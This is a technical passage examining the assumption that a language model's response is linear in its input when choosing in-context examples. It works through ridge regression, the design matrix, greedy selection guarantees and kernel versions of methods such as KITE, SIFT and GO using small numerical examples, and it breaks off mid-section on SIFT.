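# Treating a language model's response as locally linear in its input when analysing in-context learning

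## What the assumption says

In in-context learning, a language model uses worked examples in its prompt to answer a new question, with its weights unchanged. For example, to classify a film review as positive or negative, someone can write out a few labelled reviews, add the unlabelled one, and let the model continue the text. Accuracy depends a good deal on which examples the prompt includes. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, found gaps of up to 16.3% between prompts built from the most helpful examples and those built from the most harmful ones.

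Choosing good examples for a prompt is hard because nobody has a usable formula for how a large model's answer depends on its prompt. Some researchers therefore assume that, for any one query, the model's response is a linear function of its input, with coefficients that may change from query to query. Choosing examples then becomes a least-squares problem, a kind that statisticians have studied for two centuries. As a description of a whole language model, the assumption is false, because every layer contains nonlinear steps. How much that matters depends on the exact assumption, which differs considerably between papers that use the word "linear".

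A small prompt will serve as the running case:

> The cast is superb. It is positive.
> The plot makes no sense. It is negative.
> The acting is wonderful but the ending drags. It is

The first two lines are examples, each an input with its label. The last line is the query, the new input the model must answer. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes the general layout as a number of input–label pairs, joined by separators and followed by the query, and defines the model's answer as the most probable next token. The examples come from an example bank, a pool of labelled items. One commonly used bank for SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, holds 8,534 items. There are more than 10¹⁷ ways to pick five of them, too many to try them all.

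To do algebra on text, we represent each piece of text as an embedding, a vector built so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two, one for praise of the acting and one for praise of the story. Let the review of the cast be (2, 0), the review of the plot be (0, −2), and the query be z = (2, −1). A positive label is +1 and a negative label is −1.

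### The formal statement

Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *KITE*, a method for choosing examples, state the assumption as follows. Given a query z, there is an unknown parameter vector θ such that the response y to any feature vector x is

y = x·θ + η, with η drawn from N(0, 1).

Here x·θ is the dot product of the two vectors, and η is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance one. A footnote adds that θ can vary with z. The stated reason for the assumption is to make the problem "mathematically tractable". The paper does not argue that language models work this way.

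In the running case, θ = (0.5, 0.5) would mean that each unit of praise, for acting or for story, adds half a point to the response. A query about a documentary's accuracy could have a different θ. The equation's main restriction is that, within one query, the same θ must apply to every example in the bank that might go into the prompt.

The statement also combines a claim about the data with a claim about the model. It uses one equation for both the y attached to each example, which is a label from the bank, and the response to the query, which comes from the language model. Singh and colleagues then take the model's prediction at z to be whatever a least-squares fit to the chosen examples would predict. The claim about the data is that, for this query, labels follow a linear rule. The claim about the model is that it recovers that rule from the examples roughly as least squares would. One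 could accept either claim without the other. Neither is literally true of the film reviews, because a label that is always +1 or −1 cannot equal a linear score plus Gaussian noise.

The equation multiplies x and z by the same θ, even though the two vectors can contain different kinds of information. When Singh and colleagues checked a property of their objective on real text, they embedded each example together with its correct label, but embedded each query from its text alone.

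### Ridge regression, the design matrix and the Jacobian

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty β on large coefficients. It picks the θ̂ that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·θ)² + β‖θ‖².

The penalty is needed because five examples in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the size of one of the embeddings in the *KITE* experiments, leave infinitely many perfect fits. Any positive β gives a single solution that is one of these fits or close to one. The solution is θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xᵢyᵢ, where V, the design matrix, equals β times the identity plus the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the chosen examples. V, which contains no labels, records which directions in embedding space the examples cover and how heavily.

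With β = 1 and both reviews in the prompt, V has 5 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and θ̂ is (0.4, 0.4). Without the penalty, θ̂ would be (0.5, 0.5). The prediction for the query is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is mildly positive. V also gives the predictive uncertainty, zᵀV⁻¹z, which measures how poorly the chosen examples determine the linear prediction at the query. This uncertainty is 5 with no examples, 1.8 with only the review of the cast, and 1 with both reviews. The selection rule in *KITE* starts from the aim of making it small.

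Ridge regression and a prompted language model both take labelled pairs and a query and return a prediction. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that ordinary least squares can be viewed as an in-context learner for linear models. This similarity is useful for more than choosing examples. *TICDA* (2026) fits a ridge regression to the internal representations of a model for tabular data because the regression has explicit coefficients, and each context example's contribution to them can be traced.

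Linear coefficients can also come from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input coordinate j changes. If the output is a single number, such as the model's score for "positive", the Jacobian is one row, usually called the gradient. A language model's Jacobian is large. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, each token's embedding has 3,072 coordinates, so every token in the prompt has its own 3,072-by-3,072 matrix (Golden, 2025, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*). Ridge regression estimates coefficients from labelled data, whereas the Jacobian is computed by differentiating the network at one particular input, and a different input generally gives a different Jacobian.

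### Three things called "the input"

A sentence such as "the response is linear in the input" has at least three meanings in this literature.

In *KITE* the input is the feature vector of one example, such as (2, 0) for the review of the cast. An encoder computes it from that example's text before any prompt exists. *TICDA* also uses one vector per example, but takes it from a hidden layer of the model, where it depends on everything else in the context. So even when "input" means one vector per example, adding an example can change the other examples' vectors in *TICDA* but not in *KITE*.

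Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, use the word for the embedding of the whole prompt, examples and query together. They write it φ(S, x), where S is the set of examples and x is now the query. They choose a reference prompt with examples S₀, take the gradient of the model's output there, and estimate the output for other examples as

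f(φ(S, x)) ≈ f(φ(S₀, x)) + ∇f · (φ(S, x) − φ(S₀, x)).

Subtracting one prompt's embedding from another's requires both to have the same shape, so the prompts are padded to equal length. The coefficients of the linear approximation are the gradient, so they depend on the query.

In the remaining meaning, the input is a list with one entry for each available example, 1 if the prompt includes it and 0 if not. Nguyen and Wong fit a linear function of this list to a model's accuracy on held-out questions, and treat each coefficient as the influence of that example. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) does something similar but weights each 1 by how closely the example resembles the held-out questions. ContextCite, a method for tracing a response to its sources, applies the idea to sentences in a document. According to *SelfCite*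 (2025), it leaves out random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a sparse linear function to the results.

Different linearity assumptions are easy to confuse because they can lead to identical algebra. Purohit and colleagues use a design matrix of the same form as the one in *KITE*, with a regularised least-squares estimate and a noise term. But each of their data points is a whole set of examples that they have tested by running a language model. In *KITE*, each data point is one labelled review, and the selection step never calls the language model.

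Linearity in one sense also does not imply linearity in another. If accuracy, or any other response, is linear in the inclusion list, an example adds the same amount whatever else is in the prompt. In ridge regression on example features, the amount an example adds depends on the other examples. In the running case with β = 1, the review of the cast alone moves the prediction for the query from 0 to 0.8. A second review with the same embedding and label moves it only from 0.8 to about 0.89, because V already includes that direction. Accepting the equation in *KITE* therefore means rejecting a strictly additive account of examples, at least for the fitted prediction.

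Taking derivatives with respect to the inclusion list requires values between 0 and 1, and it is not obvious what it means for a review to be 40% in the prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) study deletions from a prompt in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, and say there is no consensus on how to implement partial inclusion. They gradually mask the model's attention to a token, but add that not every implementation will have the regularity their method needs.

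### How strong a claim "linear" makes

The word "linear" is also ambiguous. The strongest claim is that one set of coefficients gives the response at every input, however far apart the inputs are. *KITE* assumes this for the features of examples, with the equation holding for any x once z is given. It assumes much less across queries, because θ can change from one query to the next.

Local linearity is a weaker condition than linearity. It means that a function is close to its first-order approximation throughout a neighbourhood of a point. If the function's second derivative is bounded, Taylor's theorem shows that the error is at most half the bound on the second derivative times the squared distance from the point. Halving the distance therefore reduces the bound on the error to a quarter.

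A pointwise linear map is weaker still. It is a matrix that reproduces a function's output at one input but need not approximate the function at nearby inputs. Such a matrix exists for any nonzero input, and there are infinitely many if the input has more than one dimension. Its existence is therefore no evidence about the function.

The function f(x) = x² illustrates these points at x = 3. No single straight line fits f everywhere. The tangent at x = 3 has slope 6 and passes through 9, so at 3.1 it predicts 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6, while the true value is 9.61. The error of 0.01 is exactly half the second derivative, which is 2, times 0.1². The pointwise map "multiply by 3" gives the correct value at 3, but at 3.1 it gives 9.3.

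| x | x² | Tangent at 3 | "Multiply by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.05 | 9.3025 | 9.3 | 9.15 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 12 |

At x = 3, writing x² as x times x and freezing one factor at its current value gives the linear map "multiply by 3". Golden treats a language model in much the same way, holding the nonlinear factors in its normalisation, activation and attention steps at their values for one prompt and then differentiating what remains. Multiplying the resulting "detached Jacobian" by the prompt's embeddings reproduces the model's output embedding with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output this way, because a tangent needs its constant term as well as its slope. For x² at 3, the slope times the input is 6 × 3 = 18, and adding the tangent's constant term of −9 gives the correct value of 9.

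Golden's title calls the models "locally linear", which is misleading because the paper states that the reconstruction holds at the given input and not in the neighbourhood around it. In this report's terms, it is a pointwise linear map. It can help explain an answer the model has already given, but it can't be used to predict what happens when someone swaps one review for another.

That requires at least local linearity, and the swap has to stay inside the neighbourhood where the linear approximation holds. Deleting an example is a large step by this standard, because it changes the example's entry in the inclusion list from 1 to 0. Liaw and colleagues warn that local linearisation can underestimate the effect of such deletions, and their method keeps higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion around the full prompt.

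There are roughly four views of the assumption. Singh and colleagues treat it as a convenience and judge it by whether the examples it selects improve accuracy. Others look for local linearity in the workings of transformers, the networks behind language models. They build on experiments such as those in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which trained transformers on prompts made from linear functions and compared their predictions with least squares. Zhang and colleagues rely on smoothness, arguing that near a reference prompt the model's output is close enough to its tangent for the tangent to replace a full run of the model. Sceptics reply that real prompts change in jumps, that the order of the examples alone can change the answer, and that a model's response to labels and its boundaries between classes are too irregular for any of these linear accounts.

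## Choosing examples by least squares: the case for a convenient model

A linear model used only to choose examples does not need to be true. The language model still produces the answer, so a bad linear model can at worst pick a bad prompt. The sets of examples that the linear model ranks highly need only tend to help the language model, which is a much weaker requirement than predicting the language model's response.

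Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) take this position openly in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*. Their method, SIFT, chooses texts on which to fine-tune a language model for a single prompt. The selection problem is nearly the same as in in-context learning, although fine-tuning changes the model's weights. They assume that the correct scores for the next token are a linear function of a fixed embedding. They call this a surrogate model and stress that they use it only to select data, after which they fine-tune the whole network. They suggest that the surrogate is not far off because a few gradient steps should not change the network's internal representations much.

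The usual alternative, nearest-neighbour retrieval, takes the examples whose embeddings lie closest to the query. It also has an implicit model, since Singh and colleagues remark that it would be the natural choice if a nearest-neighbour rule were also making the final prediction. Because it scores each example separately, it can fill a prompt with near copies. Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a question about Michael Jordan's age and how many children he has, for which nearest-neighbour retrieval returned two sentences about his age, while SIFT returned one about his age and one about his children. They also prove that the N nearest neighbours may reduce uncertainty about the response no further than the single closest one. A linear model is about the simplest in which an example's value depends on what the prompt already contains.

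### From prediction error to a selection rule

KITE chooses a set S of at most k examples so that ridge regression on S predicts well at the query z. The error to minimise is |z·(θ − θ̂)|, where θ̂ is the ridge estimate. Singh and colleagues cannot compute this error before choosing S, because θ is unknown, so they minimise a standard upper bound on it.

The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Substituting y = x·θ + η into the formula for θ̂ gives

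z·(θ − θ̂) = β zᵀV⁻¹θ − Σ (zᵀV⁻¹xᵢ) ηᵢ.

The term with θ in it is the error that the penalty causes by pulling the coefficients towards zero. It is at most √β‖θ‖ times the square root of zᵀV⁻¹z. The sum is the error from noise in the labels, and its variance is at most zᵀV⁻¹z. So for any set chosen without looking at the labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|z·(θ − θ̂)| ≤ (√β‖θ‖ + √(2 log(2/δ))) · √(zᵀV⁻¹z).

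The terms in brackets don't depend on which examples are in S, so the choice of examples affects the bound only through the predictive uncertainty zᵀV⁻¹z, which doesn't involve θ or any label. If θ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/β in every direction, zᵀV⁻¹z is also the posterior variance of z·θ given the examples.

Adding an example x changes V to V + xxᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse without inverting a matrix again:

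(V + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = V⁻¹ − V⁻¹xxᵀV⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x).

Multiplying by zᵀ on the left and z on the right shows that the uncertainty falls by

(zᵀV⁻¹x)² / (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x).

This is the relevance term in KITE. In the film-review case, with β = 1 and an empty prompt, the review of the cast scores 4²/(1 + 4) = 3.2, which lowers the uncertainty from 5 to 1.8. The review of the plot then scores 0.8 and lowers it to 1.

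The selection procedure is greedy. It computes the gain for every example in the bank, picks the example with the largest gain, updates V⁻¹, and repeats until it has k examples. It never reconsiders an earlier pick. Choosing five reviews from the SST-5 bank takes about 43,000 evaluations of the formula, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check more than 10¹⁷ possible sets.

In their June 2026 revision, Singh and colleagues measured how long it took to choose 50 examples from that bank and get the language model's answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a query took 2.61 seconds, compared with 2.42 for a keyword search. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the times were 0.23 and 0.20 seconds.

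Statisticians call the choice of inputs at which to observe a response "optimal experimental design", and the average prediction variance over a set of target points the "V-optimality criterion". KITE's relevance objective is this criterion with one target point. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) notes that finding the best set of limited size under the general criterion is NP-hard. No known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, which is a good reason to settle for a greedy procedure.

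### What the rule rewards

Since the labels have dropped out, relabelling the review of the cast as negative, or even mislabelling the whole bank, would leave every score unchanged unless the label is part of the text that the encoder turns into x. The advantage is that someone can choose the examples before paying for labels. Whether labels fixed in a bank can obey a θ that changes with the query is a separate problem.

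For the first pick, V is just β times the identity, and the gain simplifies to

(z·x)² / (β(β + ‖x‖²)).

If all embeddings have the same length, the selected example is the one with the largest absolute cosine similarity to the query. In practice this will usually be the nearest neighbour. The sign does not matter because in a linear model the response to −x is minus the response to x, so observing either is equally informative. Hübotter and colleagues criticise nearest-neighbour retrieval for ignoring such opposites. This criticism is less clearly valid for text, because a review with the opposite embedding need not have the opposite label.

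The later picks are easier to understand through an identity that holds for any set of examples:

zᵀV⁻¹z = (1/β) · min over w of [ ‖z − Σ wᵢxᵢ‖² + β‖w‖² ].

The uncertainty is therefore low when a weighted sum of the examples, with small weights, is close to the query. The best weights are wᵢ = zᵀV⁻¹xᵢ, and ridge regression uses the same weights to predict Σ wᵢyᵢ from the labels. With both film reviews in the prompt, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The weighted sum of the examples is then (1.6, −0.8), which approximates the query (2, −1), and the prediction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.4, as before.

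Five examples span at most five dimensions, and an embedding may have 3,072. Any part of the query outside the span adds its squared length divided by β to the uncertainty, while for a part inside the span the divisor is the sum of β and the strength with which the examples cover that direction. In the accuracy experiments in KITE's first version, from September 2025, β was 0.02. For embeddings of length one, each unit of squared length outside the span then adds 50 to the uncertainty, compared with about 0.98 for a unit in a direction that one example covers.

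So with few examples and a small β, the rule mainly selects examples whose span contains the query or comes close to containing it. That is a fairly natural aim even for someone who doubts the linear model. It means choosing examples that together contain the query's features, which is roughly what is needed in the Michael Jordan case.

### Duplicates and the diversity term

Once the query is inside the span, the rule behaves differently. Take β = 1, a query z = (1, 1), and a bank of three examples, where a and b are both (1, 1) and c is (0, 2). With an empty prompt, a gains 4/3 ≈ 1.333 and c gains 4/5 = 0.8, so the rule takes a (or b, which ties with it). Now

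V = [2 1; 1 2] and V⁻¹ = ⅓ [2 −1; −1 2],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The duplicate b gains (2/3)²/(1 + 2/3) ≈ 0.267. For c the numerator is the same, but the denominator is 1 + 8/3, so the gain is only about 0.121. Relevance alone takes the duplicate.

This makes sense under the linear model, which treats b's label as a fresh measurement with its own noise, so averaging the two labels gives a more reliable value at exactly the point of interest. A language model that reads the same review twice with the same label gets no new measurement. Singh and colleagues forbid choosing an item twice on the grounds that duplicates give the model no additional context, but their rule still allows two separate entries in the bank that say almost the same thing.

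KITE deals with near copies by adding a diversity term. Each candidate's score becomes

(zᵀV⁻¹x)² / (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x) + λ log(1 + xᵀV⁻¹x),

where λ sets the weight on diversity. The logarithm is the amount by which x increases log det V. Maximising that determinant is a classical goal called D-optimal design. Half of the increase is also the information that one more label would give about the whole of θ, under the Gaussian prior mentioned above. The query does not appear in it, so the term rewards any direction that the prompt has not yet covered.

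| Prompt so far | Candidate | Relevance | Diversity, with λ = 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | a | 1.333 | 0.549 | 1.883 |
| empty | c | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.605 |
| a | b | 0.267 | 0.255 | 0.522 |
| a | c | 0.121 | 0.650 | 0.771 |

With λ = 0.5, c beats the duplicate, as it would for any λ above about 0.18. But under the linear model, choosing c leaves more uncertainty at the query, 0.545 with a and c compared with 0.4 with a and b. If the linear model were exactly right and only this query mattered, λ should be zero. Singh and colleagues justify the term by saying that the fitted model should do well on all queries like those in the bank. The term is probably better seen as protection against the ways a real prompt differs from a set of independent noisy measurements. It is unclear how much this protection helps. In the June 2026 revision, moving λ from 0 to 1 changed average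 classification accuracy by at most one percentage point for each kernel.

Selecting for relevance alone can still favour a new example over a duplicate. The case above is an exception because a points in exactly the direction of the query, so no part of the query lies outside the span. In the film-review case, once the review of the cast has been chosen, a second copy of it would gain about 0.36, while the review of the plot would gain 0.8 because the query's criticism of the story is still uncovered. With β = 0.02 instead of 1, these gains become about 0.5 and 50. SIFT, which minimises the same uncertainty, relies on this effect and has no separate diversity term. Hübotter and colleagues report that a smaller penalty shifts SIFT's choices towards diversity and a larger one towards relevance.

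On the Pile, a large collection of text, SIFT consistently beat nearest-neighbour retrieval, and the surrogate's uncertainty estimates predicted how much a given prompt would gain from fine-tuning. This supports the surrogate better than an accuracy score alone would, because it shows that a quantity computed from the surrogate carries information about the real network. But the evidence comes from fine-tuning and may not carry over to examples placed in a prompt.

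### How close greedy selection comes to the best set

An objective is submodular if an example adds less the more examples the set already contains. If such an objective is also increasing and starts at zero, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The diversity term is submodular, but the relevance objective is not, because one example can make another more useful.

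Suppose a query concerns only the story, z = (0, 1), again with β = 1. One review praises only the acting, (3, 0), and another praises the acting a lot and the story a little, (3, 1). Alone, the acting review gives no gain, because it has no component in the query's direction, and the mixed review gives a gain of only 0.09. But adding the acting review to a prompt that already contains the mixed one gives a further gain of 0.25, because a linear fit can subtract one review from the other and isolate the effect of the story.

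The submodularity ratio, γ, measures how bad such cases get. For a set already chosen and a group of further examples, take the fraction whose numerator is the sum of the gains from adding each member of the group alone and whose denominator is the gain from adding them all together. γ is the smallest value of this fraction over all such choices. For the two reviews it is 0.09/0.34, or about 0.26. *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), by Das and Kempe, introduced the ratio to study which variables to include in a regression. By the identity above, KITE's problem is almost the same, with the query as the regression target and the examples as the variables.

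Their argument for greedy selection also applies here. At any step, adding the whole best set would close the remaining gap to the optimum. By the definition of γ, the gains from adding its members individually sum to at least γ times that gap. The set has at most k members, so the best single example closes at least a fraction γ/k of the gap. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − γ/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than e^(−γ). Greedy selection therefore achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible gain.

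The guarantee has to be stated for the gain in the objective. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) states it for non-negative, nondecreasing functions, and *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) subtracts the objective's value at the empty set before applying it. In the first version of KITE, Singh and colleagues state it for f = −zᵀV⁻¹z, which is negative. Multiplying a negative number by a fraction between 0 and 1 makes it larger, so the theorem as printed implies that greedy selection beats the optimum. In the example with a, b and c, the printed inequality would require greedy selection to reach at least −0.25 even with γ = 1, but the best pair reaches only −0.4.

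The repair is simple. Define the gain over the empty set as

F(S) = ‖z‖²/β − zᵀV⁻¹z,

which starts at zero and can only grow. Then F(greedy) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · F(best). In the same case the best pair has F = 1.6, and with γ = 1 the guarantee would be about 1.01. Greedy selection in fact finds the best pair. The procedure itself is unaffected by the mistake, because subtracting a constant does not change which example gains most.

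Even the corrected guarantee allows greedy selection to do much worse than the best set. With β = 0.02 and a query of length one, the uncertainty starts at 50. If the best set would reduce it to 1, the gain would be 49. With γ = 0.8, greedy selection is guaranteed at least 55% of that gain, or 27, so it could leave an uncertainty of 23. The error bound depends on the square root of the uncertainty, so it would be nearly five times as large as for the best set. Greedy selection may well do much better on real embeddings, but the theorem does not guarantee it. When the diversity term is included, a guarantee for the combined score no longer limits the uncertainty at the query.

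Singh and colleagues also give a formula for a lower bound on γ, namely 1/(1 + (k − 1)μ), where μ is the largest overlap between any two available examples, measured by

|xᵢᵀV⁻¹xⱼ| / √((1 + xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ)(1 + xⱼᵀV⁻¹xⱼ)).

The formula fails for the acting review and the mixed review. Their overlap is 0.86, so by the formula γ should be at least 0.54, but it is 0.26. The proof keeps only the leading terms of a series, which is accurate only when the examples barely overlap. An eigenvalue argument gives the bound 1 − (k − 1)μ, which always holds. It nearly matches the published bound when overlaps are tiny, but it becomes useless once (k − 1)μ reaches 1. For five examples that happens at an overlap of 0.25, which two reviews of similar films could easily exceed.

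The measured ratios are therefore the better evidence. Singh and colleagues embedded the first 500 items of each of five datasets, drew random starting sets and queries, and chose groups of further examples that were far apart. They recorded the smallest ratio for each setting. They describe the results as typically 0.8 or higher, which holds for 41 of the 60 settings. The ratios on SST-5 were lower, between 0.69 and 0.75 at β = 1. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, the ratio was 0.40 for groups of five, which corresponds to a guarantee of only about a third of the best gain.

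These numbers probably make the method look better than it is. The smallest value in a random sample is never below the true minimum and may be above it, and groups of widely separated examples are likely to overlap less than the near copies that cause trouble. The measurements also used values of β from 1 to 11, whereas the accuracy experiments used 0.02. Singh and colleagues note that a larger β moves the ratio closer to 1, so the ratio in the accuracy experiments may have been much lower.

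They did run one test in which the linear assumption was true by construction. They generated artificial data from a linear rule in five dimensions, chose five points for a query, fitted ridge regression to them, and measured the average error. With pools of 1,000 to 5,000 points, KITE's linear version had errors between 0.75 and 1.09, compared with 3.75 to 4.25 for nearest-neighbour retrieval and 2.7 to 3.0 for a determinantal point process, which favours sets that are both relevant and varied.

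A second test on the same kind of data shifted the queries away from the pool. All three methods had errors between 67 and 87, and with no shift KITE's was slightly the largest, at 68.2 against 67.7. The two tests should nearly agree when there is no shift, and the reported set-up does not explain why their errors differ so much. Even the favourable test uses five points in five dimensions, so the chosen points can span the whole space, which five prompt examples with 3,072 coordinates each cannot do.

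### GO, an earlier method with the same rule

Before KITE, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to prompts in *Optimal Design for Adaptive In-Context Prompt Tuning in Large Language Models*. They consider a bank of unlabelled examples, a set of K queries, and a budget for having experts label T examples. One of their motivating tasks is to name the common theme of three films, such as "Lion King", "Jungle Book" and "Tarzan". Several answers are plausible, so a few well-chosen labelled examples can show the model which sort of theme is wanted.

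Their method, called GO for G-optimal design, also takes its measure of uncertainty from a linear model with Gaussian noise. At each step it chooses the example x that minimises

max over the K queries of zᵀ(Σ̂⁻¹ + xxᵀ)⁻¹z,

where Σ̂ is the covariance of θ given the examples chosen so far. The formula contains no labels. Mukherjee and colleagues see that as a drawback when the real model is nonlinear, and propose a costlier alternative, SAL, that simulates labels with the language model.

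With one query, noise of variance one and a prior variance of 1/β, Σ̂⁻¹ is exactly the design matrix V. The maximum over queries disappears, and by Sherman–Morrison the quantity that GO minimises is

zᵀV⁻¹z − (zᵀV⁻¹x)² / (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x).

The part before the minus sign is the same for every candidate, so GO picks the x with the largest relevance term, as KITE does when λ = 0. KITE extends this linear rule by adding a diversity term and a kernel version, and by building a new prompt for every query.

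With several queries at once, GO chooses somewhat diverse examples without needing a separate diversity term. Suppose we have the same a, b and c but two queries, (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with an initial uncertainty of 2. Choosing a would lower the uncertainty only for (1, 1), leaving the maximum at 2. Choosing c lowers both uncertainties to 1.2, so GO takes c first and then one of the duplicates, rather than both duplicates.

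*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) recounts Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 result that, when the queries cover the whole space, minimising the largest prediction variance is equivalent to maximising the determinant. The equivalence is for the proportions in which a large experiment samples each input, so it holds only loosely for a prompt with five examples. Still, it explains KITE's two terms. The relevance term is the design criterion for a single query, the diversity term is close to the criterion for all possible queries, and λ sets their relative weight.

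Mukherjee and colleagues prove that their objective lacks the diminishing returns that the standard greedy guarantee needs. They bound the uncertainty directly instead, by assuming a particular structure for the bank. Examples close to the queries must have inner products of at least α with one another and at most β′ with all the remaining examples. If β′ ≥ 1 − α² and

T ≤ α² / ((β′ + √2) β′ d),

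where d is the number of dimensions, the uncertainty at each query is at most 1/(α²T + 1) + (1 − α²). When α is close to 1, this falls roughly in proportion to 1/T.

Those conditions are extremely strict. In the paper's text experiments, T is 5 and d is 768. For embeddings of length one, the theorem then requires the relevant examples to have cosine similarities of at least 0.9999 with one another and at most about 0.0002 with everything else, so the relevant examples would have to be practically identical. In that case the bound is close to 1/(T + 1), which is exactly the uncertainty after T noisy labels for the same input. The theorem thus covers the case where all the benefit comes from measuring the same thing repeatedly, which is where the linear model differs most from a language model.

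The experiments are more informative. Mukherjee and colleagues used three open models (Mistral-7B, Vicuna-13B and Falcon-40B) with 20 queries and five labelled examples, and averaged the results over ten trials. The baselines included a random choice of examples and a nearest-neighbour rule. The tasks were classification and regression on tables of numbers, abstract patterns (Falcon-40B only), and three text tasks, such as guessing a film's genre from its title. This table shows how often GO had a lower, equal or higher average error than the random choice, across all combinations of task and model.

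| Tasks | GO better than random | Equal | GO worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, classification | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Tables, regression | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Abstract patterns | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Text classification | 8 | 0 | 1 |

On text tasks, GO used embeddings and beat random choice in eight of nine comparisons. On classification from tables, it used the raw columns and did no better than random choice. This may be because the linear rule depends on the quality of its features, and text embeddings already arrange inputs by meaning, while raw columns don't. The individual differences are uncertain. On the film-genre task with Vicuna-13B, for instance, the error was 0.02 for GO and 0.10 for random choice, but the latter had a spread of 0.20 across trials.

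GO also beat the nearest-neighbour rule in 26 of 31 comparisons, but this is weak evidence about KITE's setting. The nearest-neighbour rule had to choose five examples for 20 queries at once, and it scored each example by its similarity to the closest query, so all five could match just one or two queries. On the text tasks it did worse than random choice in seven of nine comparisons. Nearest neighbours are a much stronger baseline when each query gets its own prompt, and the advantage of a least-squares rule then has to come from how it combines examples for that query.

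## Weaker assumptions that keep the selection rule

A linear response with Gaussian noise justifies choosing examples by zᵀV⁻¹z. Other models of the response, some of them much more plausible, also lead to this quantity or one close to it.

### Replacing inner products with kernels

In their June 2026 revision, Singh and colleagues build KITE on a kernel, a similarity function that lets a linear method work in a richer feature space. Let φ(x) be a longer vector computed from the embedding x, for example its coordinates and their products. A response that is linear in φ(x) can be nonlinear in x. The kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′), which has a short formula for some choices of φ. With 768-dimensional embeddings, the cubic kernel (x·x′ + 1)³ corresponds to a φ with about 76 million coordinates, but computing the kernel only requires taking x·x′, adding 1 and cubing the result.

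The selection rule never needs φ itself. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are φ(xᵢ) for the chosen examples, so that V = βI + ΦᵀΦ. Write G for ΦΦᵀ, the matrix of kernel values among the chosen examples, and g(z) for Φφ(z), the list of kernel values between those examples and the query. Multiplying out gives VΦᵀ = Φᵀ(G + βI), and therefore V⁻¹Φᵀ = Φᵀ(G + βI)⁻¹. Since βI = V − ΦᵀΦ,

βV⁻¹ = I − V⁻¹ΦᵀΦ = I − Φᵀ(G + βI)⁻¹Φ.

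Multiplying by φ(z) on both sides turns every remaining inner product into a kernel value:

φ(z)ᵀV⁻¹φ(z) = (1/β) [k(z, z) − g(z)ᵀ(G + βI)⁻¹g(z)].

With five examples, the only matrix to invert is 5 by 5, even if φ has infinitely many coordinates.

The gain from adding an example x works the same way. Let

k_S(z, x) = k(z, x) − g(z)ᵀ(G + βI)⁻¹g(x),

which is the similarity of z and x that remains after allowing for the chosen set S. Adding x lowers the uncertainty by

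k_S(z, x)² / (β(β + k_S(x, x))).

If the kernel is the plain inner product, this reduces to the earlier formula, and the review of the cast again scores 4²/(1 × 5) = 3.2.

The revised KITE score drops the factor 1/β and adds λ log(β + k_S(x, x)) for diversity. Dropping the factor changes nothing when λ is zero. Otherwise, the same λ gives diversity 1/β times as much weight relative to relevance as in the first version's formula, or 50 times as much at β = 0.02, the value used in the experiments.

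The choice of kernel can change the ranking considerably. The Gaussian kernel of width 1, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), depends only on distance. In the film-review case, with β = 1 and an empty prompt, the review of the cast is four times as valuable as the review of the plot under the inner product, and about 55 times under the Gaussian kernel. The linear rule would also, oddly, give a review with the embedding (−2, 1), exactly opposite to the query, a gain of 4.2, more than either real review. Under the Gaussian kernel, its gain is practically zero.

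The assumption y = x·θ + η now becomes y = h(x) + η, where h is some fixed function in the space that the kernel generates. Singh and colleagues say they do not assume language models are kernel machines. They point out that some kernels are universal, which means that functions in the kernel's space can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The Gaussian kernel is one example.

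This is still an assumption about h, because the error bound contains ‖h‖ in place of ‖θ‖. The norm grows as h varies more rapidly, and a function that jumps from −1 to +1 at a boundary isn't in the Gaussian kernel's space. Universality also describes only what is possible with enough data. With five examples, the prediction depends heavily on how the kernel measures similarity, which Singh and colleagues treat as a setting to tune. As in the original assumption, one function governs both the labels in the bank and the response to the query, the noise is independent across examples, and the order of the examples has no effect.

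### The same criterion in SIFT

SIFT, the method for choosing fine-tuning texts, uses this criterion too. At each step, Hübotter and colleagues choose the text that minimises

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − g(z)ᵀ(G + λ′I)⁻¹g(z).

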